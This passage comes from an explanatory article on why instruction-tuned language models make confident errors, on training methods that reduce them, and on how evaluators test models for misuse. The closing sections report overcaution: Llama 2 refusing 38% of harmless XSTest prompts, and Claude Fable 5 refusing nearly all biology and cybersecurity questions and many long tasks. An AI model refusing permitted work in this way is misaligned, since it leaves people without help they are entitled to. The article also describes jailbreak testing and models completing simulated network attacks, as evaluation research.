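| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
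| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even without the template, tuned models made at least four times as many confident errors as base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that the training accounts for most of the increase, but their counts don't support this for every model. About half of Mistral's increase remained without the template, but only a third of Qwen's and a seventh of Llama's. Because the instruction and examples were missing, we can't tell how much of the difference the template caused.

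The counts also differ from those in the main comparison, where Mistral-7B's confident errors rose from 97 to 1,366 and Qwen3-8B's from 50 to 1,768. Qwen's errors therefore rose 35-fold in the main comparison but 10-fold in the template experiment. The template experiment's counts match a breakdown by question set in the appendix, so they may come from a separate run, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The paper also reports the tuned Mistral's count of 1,630 elsewhere for the same model after extra DPO training, so one of the two entries could be a mistake.

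The study's accuracy figures are inconsistent. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after tuning in the main comparison, but the breakdown by question set implies a rise from about 36% to 48%. The study is therefore not good evidence that tuning makes models less accurate. The increase in confident errors is much better supported, although its size is uncertain. It appears in every version of the counts and fits the calibration results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

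### From base model to RLVR

A comparison of only the first and last models can't show which stage of tuning caused a change. The open Tülu 3 recipe makes a finer comparison possible because its developers released the model after each stage. Huang and colleagues tested the version built on Llama-3.1-8B with the same 22,267 questions:

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident right answers, as a share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were right |
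|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 (0.3%) | 6.5% | 96% |
| After SFT | 258 (1.2%) | 13.3% | 92% |
| After DPO | 621 (2.8%) | 21.3% | 88% |
| After RLVR | 852 (3.8%) | 24.6% | 87% |

Confident errors increased at every stage. SFT multiplied them by the most, about four times, but DPO added the largest number, 363. (The base model's 63 is another figure that differs from the main comparison, which gives 38 for the same model.)

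Confident right answers also increased at every stage, and by far more in absolute terms than confident wrong ones. Whether the final model is better for a user who sees only confident answers depends on how much harm an error does. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 3 points for a wrong one, the base model would score 5.7 points per 100 questions and the final model 13.1. With a penalty of 9 points, the base model would score 4.0 and the final model −9.9. The final model would suit a quiz app, but the base model's rare confident answers would be safer where a mistake could do serious harm.

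The stages are easy to compare here because answers stayed about three tokens long. Zephyr's stages are harder to compare because its answer length changed. At a threshold of 0.95, its base model made 186 confident errors, its SFT version 13 and its DPO version 655. The SFT version's count was low because it answered in whole sentences of about 10 to 12 tokens, not because it was more cautious. A sentence can begin in many ways, so words such as "The" had lower probabilities and pulled the average down. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT version made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

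To avoid this problem, they also measured the entropy of each model's probabilities for the first token, which is lower when the model is more certain. It fell at every stage for both models. In Tülu 3, it fell from 3.63 for the base model to 2.82, 2.15 and finally 1.94. First-token entropy is less informative when answers are full sentences, because a model may be certain that its answer begins with "The" but unsure of the name that follows. For Tülu 3's short answers, it is good evidence that each stage made the model put more probability on one answer.

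However, base models also give false answers with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues found that both base and tuned models sometimes gave a confident wrong answer to a question they could answer correctly, at rates between 9% and 43%.

### Evidence that tuning reduces hallucination

Overconfidence and hallucination are different problems, so tuning can make a model more overconfident while reducing its false statements. The clearest evidence that tuning can reduce hallucination still comes from InstructGPT, which made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text.

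The Hallucinations Leaderboard extended the comparison to more models. Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, combined nine tests of faithfulness to a supplied text or instruction into one score, and six tests of factual knowledge into another. These are the scores out of 100 for base models and assistants built from them:

| Base model | Tuned model | Faithfulness | Factual knowledge |
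|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.9 → 38.7 | 40.1 → 42.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | 37.9 → 37.1 | 40.1 → 51.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 39.8 → 42.3 | 44.5 → 44.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.6 → 43.3 | 55.4 → 50.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | 38.6 → 36.1 | 55.4 → 55.1 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes-2.5 | 38.6 → 43.9 | 55.4 → 57.4 |
| Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B-Instruct | 32.8 → 33.6 | 41.7 → 38.9 |

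Faithfulness improved in five of the seven comparisons, and factual knowledge improved in four. Hong and colleagues see a possible trade-off, in which training a model to follow instructions and supplied texts more closely does not always make it more factually accurate.

The faithfulness score is a weak measure of closed-domain hallucination, though. It includes instruction-following tests, as well as summarization tests scored by how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A base model can fail the summarization tests by continuing the article instead of summarizing it. The instruction-following and summarization tests account for most of Mistral-7B-Instruct's gain.

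One of the separate results comes from a more direct test, NQ-Swap. Hong and colleagues gave the models a document in which the true answer had been replaced by a different name, so a faithful model should give the false name. Mistral-7B did this 69% of the time before tuning and 55% after, even though its overall faithfulness score rose. On questions about a passage that sometimes doesn't contain the answer, Llama-2-13B improved from 16% to 34% with tuning, while Llama-2-7B fell from 29% to 12%. Tuning evidently had no consistent effect on how well these models kept to a text. The models are also old, and developers have changed their training methods a great deal since.

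More recent results come from Guo and Tan, who used a grader that records abstentions separately. They were studying a different type of language model and did not compare base and tuned versions themselves, but they published results for both versions of two ordinary models:

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA: abstentions | 28.7% → 10.9% | 18.1% → 18.8% |
| PreciseWikiQA: right answers | 10.3% → 16.8% | 9.1% → 10.6% |
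| PreciseWikiQA: errors among questions attempted | 85.9% → 81.2% | 89.1% → 86.9% |
| PreciseWikiQA: errors among all questions | 61.0% → 72.3% | 72.8% → 70.6% |
| LongWiki: share of claims with support | 0.408 → 0.368 | 0.376 → 0.391 |
| LongWiki: F1@32 | 0.306 → 0.430 | 0.387 → 0.469 |
| Invented subjects accepted as real | 73.4% → 96.3% | 94.1% → 79.6% |

Tuning improved Qwen slightly on nearly every measure and made it noticeably better at rejecting invented subjects. Llama's error rate fell by almost 5 points among the questions it attempted but rose by 11 points among all questions, because it abstained much less often after tuning. The grader may have overcounted the base model's abstentions, which would exaggerate the drop in abstentions.

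On long answers, both tuned models had higher combined scores, mostly because they made many more supported claims. A smaller share of Llama's claims had support, so its articles became less reliable even though they were more informative. The grader agreed with human judges on 84% to 91% of the items they checked, so differences of 2 or 3 points are too small to rely on.

### Missing results for leading models

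Developers rarely publish base-model results for their leading models, and outsiders can't produce them because they have access only to the tuned versions. GPT-4's calibration plots from 2023 are an exception. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested how GPT-5.2 rates its own answers but could not include it in their comparison before and after tuning. The recent studies all compare base and tuned versions of open-weight models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their results may not hold for much larger models with different training, especially those specifically trained to abstain.

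System cards usually compare a new model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models are tuned, so a lower error rate could come from better pretraining, better tuning or both. To support a claim that tuning reduced hallucination, a developer would need to run the base model on the same questions as the tuned model and publish the prompts and full counts for both.

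## Why tuned models still make things up, and what training reduces it

Some of a tuned model's false answers originate in pretraining, which leaves a base model with a minimum error rate on certain facts. Tuning can bring the rate below that minimum, mainly by teaching the model to abstain. Several common training methods instead increase false answers, and most of the remedies also reduce the number of correct answers.

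### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a well-calibrated base model has a minimum hallucination rate even if its training text contains no mistakes. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, which follow no rule. For example, nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and in 200 of those cases it is the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next mention will be of someone new. So if people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, about a fifth of their questions will be about someone whose birthday isn't in that text. A model that imitates its training text will usually give a date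 anyway, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The error rate is the share of the base model's responses that are false, and "I don't know" counts as valid. *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by *N*. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It takes the responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1/*E* and compares how often they occur in the model's output and in the training text.

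With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. With only a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8%, because the third term grows from 1.5 to almost 12 points. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, the model could lower its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

The bound doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get wrong facts that appear many times in its training text, such as the titles of well-known books, or facts that follow a rule, as in arithmetic. They also see no statistical reason for closed-domain errors, which a model could avoid by checking the supplied text. Some errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably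 because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Tuned models can avoid the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its δ is large because it abstains far more often than its training text does. Any model whose hallucination rate is well below the singleton rate must be miscalibrated in this sense, although its confidence in the answers it gives can still be accurate. Miscalibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors, though. The tuned models in the before-and-after comparisons were worse calibrated than their base models and made more confident errors.

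### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach models to say "I don't know", because the tests they compete on give no credit for it. Nine of the ten popular tests they surveyed graded every answer as right or wrong, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to penalize errors and state the penalties, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

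The survey is good evidence of how developers' tests work, but not of how much the scores influence training. The incentive can't be decisive, since Google's Gemini 4 models rarely guess on AA-Omniscience. There is more direct evidence that the same kind of grading does harm when used as a training reward. In *KARL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for abstention, right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention and left the hallucination rate high.

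### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The example answers in SFT can contain facts that the model has never learned, and researchers long suspected that training on such facts teaches models to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They collected 170 answers to each question by prompting the model with ten different sets of solved examples, and classed the fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

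The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions fell almost linearly. Test accuracy dropped by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned unknown facts. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of the questions that it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, it answered 95.6% of them. At that point the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from mixed training sets made almost no difference to accuracy.

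Later work found the same effect in other models and a way to avoid most of it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

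To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about places. When the places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", the model began to make mistakes about real cities. When the names were codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42", it made almost no new mistakes, even after a million new facts. They conclude that new facts mainly disturb stored facts about similar things, and that neither a lack of storage space nor a general habit of guessing is the main cause. The evidence about guessing is weaker, because they counted an error as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. If the model had also learned to guess about people missing from its training data, the result would have been the same.

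Their remedy, self-distillation, first trains the model briefly on known facts and saves a copy. Further training then penalizes the model for moving away from the copy's probabilities. This cut the loss of old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, also protected old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. That method therefore suits developers who want to teach a style but no new facts.

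Both methods also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset:

| Training | Known facts answered correctly | Answers preferred by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Standard SFT lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points compared with the base model, but left it 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any run. Training only the attention layers improved recall but lowered preference by 3.3 points. The Alpaca results come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger models.

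Developers can also change the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a method that checks every claim in real instruction data against what the base model knows and adjusts the answers accordingly. The method reduced hallucination and preserved general abilities.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, attribute made-up content to another kind of imitation. They found that when SFT updated all of a model's weights, the model often took wrong details from training examples on similar subjects. It also copied the length of the example answers and made up content to fill the space. About 81% of the words that tuning had made much more likely appeared somewhere in the training data. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because a set of 52,000 answers contains most common words. Their comparison with LoRA, which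 trains a small set of added weights, is more convincing. LoRA with 1,000 examples produced more factual answers than full tuning with 326,000.

### Reward models that mark down hedging

Preference tuning could discourage honest uncertainty if the reward model gives it low scores. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with confident phrases 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Under the usual formula for converting scores to preferences, the gap between the plain and hedged averages means the plain statement would be preferred more than 99% of the time. The people whose judgements made up the training data were also biased against hedging, but they chose plain text slightly more often than text with confident phrases.

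*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added different confidence scores to identical responses and found that reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score. This happened even with responses that people had rejected, so the preference had little to do with quality.

These results show which answers the reward favors, but not how much training on it changes a model's behavior. The reward models are from 2024, and developers may have corrected the bias since. A developer can easily check for it by scoring the same answer with and without "I think".

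### Why reinforcement learning can break calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why base models are calibrated. They measure a model's confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its wording, by asking the same question 50 times and grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

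If a base model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could lower its training loss by making its top answer slightly less likely in all such cases. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The rest of their explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. They assume that pretraining makes every adjustment that is easy to learn, and that this kind of adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone.

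The explanation also applies to SFT, which uses the same loss as pretraining. It gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, or when a model reasons at length and can't predict its own final answer. More than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters largely fit these predictions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even very small ones, while many tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

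A poorly calibrated model can be underconfident, as base models were on school mathematics when they reasoned before answering. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts ended in a different one.

The theory also leaves open how much reinforcement learning damages calibration. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three models with RLVR and found little change in average calibration error, which went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. The errors were already large before this training, so there may have been little calibration left for it to damage.

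### Models that memorize their own inventions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards only the final answer, so it can reinforce false statements in the reasoning that led to it. A model might reason that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself and then correctly name Everest as the highest mountain. The reward makes the whole text more probable, including the false statement about Arizona.

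Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, looked for this effect in six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They trained each model on 3,609 questions about stories and, separately, on 3,609 trivia questions. They extracted a false statement from reasoning that had led to a correct answer and wrote a multiple-choice question with that statement as one of the four options. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement before the relevant training step and at later points.

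After training had reinforced the models' own false statements, they chose those statements 4.83 percentage points more often, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. Correcting the mistake in the reasoning hardly reduced the effect. On trivia, the increase was 3.8 points for statements the model had retracted and 3.9 for the others. When "None of the above" was the correct option, models chose it 7.23 points less often after training.

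Hard questions had the largest effect, probably because of how RLVR weights attempts. When only one attempt in eight is right, that attempt gets a weight of +0.875, compared with +0.25 for each correct attempt when six are right, so training reinforces any false statement in it more strongly. A mild penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

The multiple-choice format limits what can be concluded from these figures. Every option was false, so a model could become more likely to pick Arizona over other wrong places and still answer "Nepal" to an open question. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the false statements became more probable as free text, but they did not measure how often models generated them on their own. Overall accuracy rose during the same training, so the memorized errors did not cancel out its benefits.

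### Signs of ignorance that models ignore

Tuned models sometimes answer even though their internal state contains signs that they shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten tuned models just before they wrote their first token, and compared the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin an abstention. When one question was answerable and another was not, this comparison favoured answering more strongly for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet on 27% of unanswerable questions, the models still leaned toward answering. Parts of the network that favour answering acted in earlier layers, and the parts that favour abstaining often acted too late to reverse their effect.

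A small added program that read these parts of the network chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 points more often than the models' own scores did. It also cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5, whereas most methods that prevent errors make a model decline more questions it could have answered. However, the program was trained on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, and many were unanswerable because a necessary document was missing. It may be harder to detect when a question has an answer that the model lacks, such as an obscure person's birthday.

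### Rewards for abstaining

The most direct remedy is to reward "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave two small models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a reward *r* for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. The table lists this threshold and the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on multiple-choice medical questions.

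| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite (2B): right / wrong / abstained | Qwen (4B): right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

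At −0.5, neither model ever abstained, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. At 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 17.0 points and its right answers by 17.4, so it lost about one right answer for each error it avoided. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the score barely changes, going from 38.1 to 37.7 per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3 points, it rises from −16.5 to 17.1. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

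Granite stopped answering altogether at 0.3, which can't be the best policy for a model that gets nearly half the questions right. *KARL* explains how this happens. Suppose six of the eight attempts in a group are wrong and the other two are abstentions worth 0 points. The average is −0.75, so abstaining gets a weight of +0.75, and the model learns to do it more. Early in training, when groups without a right answer are common, this can continue until all eight attempts are abstentions. Learning then stops because every attempt has the same score. So a scoring rule that is fair as a test can still work badly as a training reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of such failures as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

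One solution is to vary the reward for abstaining by question. The method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), designed for models that search the web, starts with a reward of 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. It lowers this reward when the model abstains too often overall and raises it when the model abstains too rarely.

The opposite problem is that a model that never abstains may not learn to, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model tries. On open mathematics problems, Granite still never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues then ran SFT first, with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the examples. With this extra stage and a reward of −0.5, Granite got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They compare this with the untrained model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong. But reinforcement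 learning without the extra stage had reached 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that result, the model trained with the extra stage had 8 percentage points fewer wrong answers but 31 points fewer right ones.

### Rewards for calibration

Developers can train a model so that its confidence better indicates which answers are wrong, instead of training it to abstain. Software can then withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold chosen for the use. Two earlier methods, Rewarding Doubt and RLCR, have the model state its confidence and reward it when that confidence matches whether the answer is right. Yu and colleagues found that stated confidence varied even between responses that gave the same answer, so their method, CSR, uses agreement between attempts at the same question. It rewards a right answer more when the other attempts agree with it, and a wrong answer more when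 they disagree. This makes wrong answers vary between attempts, so low agreement suggests that an answer may be wrong.

The table shows average accuracy over four sets of questions, followed by average calibration error. The accuracy averages are calculated from the published scores for each set.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% / 0.173 | 33.2% / 0.259 | 42.9% / 0.201 |
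| RLVR | 44.9% / 0.186 | 33.8% / 0.258 | 44.3% / 0.206 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 38.8% / 0.197 | 33.2% / 0.122 | 29.1% / 0.133 |
| RLCR | 40.5% / 0.163 | 35.6% / 0.199 | 41.0% / 0.184 |
| CSR | 43.0% / 0.108 | 32.9% / 0.111 | 44.3% / 0.130 |

Compared with RLVR, CSR lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on Llama and 1.0 on Qwen, and did not lower it on Mistral. Rewarding Doubt calibrated Mistral almost as well as CSR did but lowered its accuracy by 15 points. The calibration errors are not perfectly comparable, because Yu and colleagues used stated confidence for Rewarding Doubt and RLCR and agreement between samples for the other methods.

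CSR alone does not make false answers much rarer. Its benefit depends on someone using the confidence to filter answers. Measuring agreement also requires generating several responses to each question, so every answer takes more compute.

### Limiting how far preference tuning goes

DPO has no natural stopping point. For each pair of answers, it lowers the loss

−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

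Here Δ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability during training minus the change in the rejected answer's, and β is a constant. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training keeps increasing Δ even if the model has no knowledge that favours either answer. Huang and colleagues see this as a main cause of confident errors. In their version, bounded-margin DPO, the loss stops falling when βΔ reaches a ceiling, which is 3.8 if the starting model is certain and falls toward 1.4 as its uncertainty increases.

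They compared the two methods over ten passes through the preference data, starting from a tuned Mistral-7B that made 1,615 confident errors on 22,267 questions:

| Passes | Standard DPO: confident errors | Standard DPO: accuracy | Bounded DPO: confident errors | Bounded DPO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 45.8% | 1,610 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
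| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

Huang and colleagues' main result is that bounded DPO produced 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO. That figure comes from the eighth training pass, where standard DPO was at its worst. At that point, bounded DPO had reduced confident errors by only 3.5% from the starting model, so it mostly prevented the damage of excessive training. After a single pass, it reduced confident errors by 2.4% to 10.8% across four starting models, and it had no real effect on Qwen3-8B.

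The method didn't measurably reduce the number of right answers, which makes it attractive even though the gain is modest. The model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU also stayed at 62.7% with bounded DPO, while it fell to 61.8% with standard DPO. But the method doesn't teach the model any facts or make it abstain. The model is wrong just as often, though a confidence filter can catch slightly more of its errors.

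Huang and colleagues also tried methods that need no retraining, which worked poorly. Telling a tuned Llama-3-8B to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of its confident errors but kept only 65.2% of its correct answers. Asking it to review its own answers removed 4.9% of the errors and kept 81.4% of the correct answers. When the newer Llama-3.1-8B was asked to review its answers, it kept only 1.9% of those it had originally got right.

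## Testing a tuned model for misuse

Evaluators need to test for misuse directly, because a falling hallucination rate is no evidence that the risk of misuse is falling. They need separate tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether it could give real help if it didn't refuse, and whether the safeguards hold against someone who keeps trying, since a model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a weak model might agree to break into a company's network but lack the skill to do it. A strong model might refuse the same request 99 times in 100 and succeed the other time.

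### Harmful requests

Refusal tests usually give the model requests it should turn down, such as one for a fake message from a bank. InstructGPT would have failed such a test with its advice to the shoplifter. Grading the responses is the difficult part, because a program that searches for "I'm sorry" will pass a model that apologizes and then helps anyway. It will also fail a model that agrees to help but writes something useless.

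StrongREJECT (Souly and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 313 harmful requests, came with a grader that judges whether an answer would be of real use. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. If a model gives the fraudster a plausible but vague message, rated 4 for convincing and 2 for specific, the score is 0.5. Souly and colleagues found that older graders greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Many of the answers jailbreaks produced were of little use. A convincing answer can also be wrong. A language model used as the grader might give full marks to a hallucinated poison recipe, so an expert should check a sample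 of answers on technical subjects.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate", the share of test conversations in which neither the response nor the model's actions broke company policy. A model can therefore pass without refusing, for example by answering only the harmless part of a request. The conversations represent difficult cases from real use, and OpenAI built the set around ones that its existing models handled badly, because its older tests had become too easy. In a related test on self-harm and violence, signs of intent usually only become clear over several messages. These scores don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with something harmful in ordinary use. OpenAI also runs the main tests without its filters, so they measure the model and not the whole product.

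Newer models can be worse at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Safety instructions in the system message on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, improved the results, as they did for Claude Opus 5 when compared with the API without a system message. A business that builds its own product on the API doesn't get those instructions automatically, so it should test refusals with the system message its product will use.

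Jailbreak tests use harmful requests that have been deliberately disguised or reworded. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a factor of five. As with the errors that ChatGPT users reported, the choice of prompts may exaggerate the gap. For the fixed jailbreak set in Astra's system card, OpenAI used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data for Astra, so the scores on that half are better evidence of how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attack.

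### Needless refusals

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a refusal test, so evaluators also need harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused 38% of them outright. The test also has 200 similar requests that are harmful, to check that a model that answers the harmless ones still refuses these.

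Developers now report both how often a model complies with malicious requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones, and lowering one rate sometimes raises the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its programming tool Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures. Improvement on both is stronger evidence of better judgement, because a model can't achieve it just by becoming more or less cautious.

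Measured refusal rates also depend on the subjects tested. Anthropic reported very low rates of needless refusal for Claude Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5, on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, saw refusals on about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 labelled ordinary science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes halfway through a task. Both sets of results can be right, because Anthropic's figure covers different subjects, but that also makes it of little use to someone choosing a model for biology.

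Even a small rate of needless refusal affects many people, because most users are honest. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

### Capability with the safeguards off

When a model refuses a task, such as attacking a test network, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have succeeded. Vals AI published one set of scores for Fable 5 that counted every refusal as a failure. Those scores are useful to a customer who wants to know what the product will do, but they would badly mislead someone trying to find out how dangerous the model is.

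Testers therefore ask developers for a version with the relevant safeguards off. The results also stay useful if the safeguards change after release or someone gets around them. This version is normally still a tuned model, since a base model may not follow instructions well enough for testers to see what it can do. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, tries to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have, which in one exercise included internet access.

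Capability tests range from single puzzles to complete attacks on simulated networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware. Sol's success rate was 14% on easy challenges, 15% on medium ones and 17% on hard ones, while Astra's was 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once. The share of challenges solved at least once measures what an attacker could achieve with repeated attempts, and it will usually be higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

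Tests of a model working alone don't measure how much it would help a person. A model that fails a task alone may still greatly help someone who can correct its mistakes. To measure that help, researchers give some volunteers the model and a web browser and others only the browser, then compare how well each group does on the same task. If 45% succeed with the model and 30% without it, the model added 15 percentage points to the success rate.

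### The Zero Energy result

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with The Last Ones, an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute had planted a 32-step route through The Last Ones for models to find, and estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

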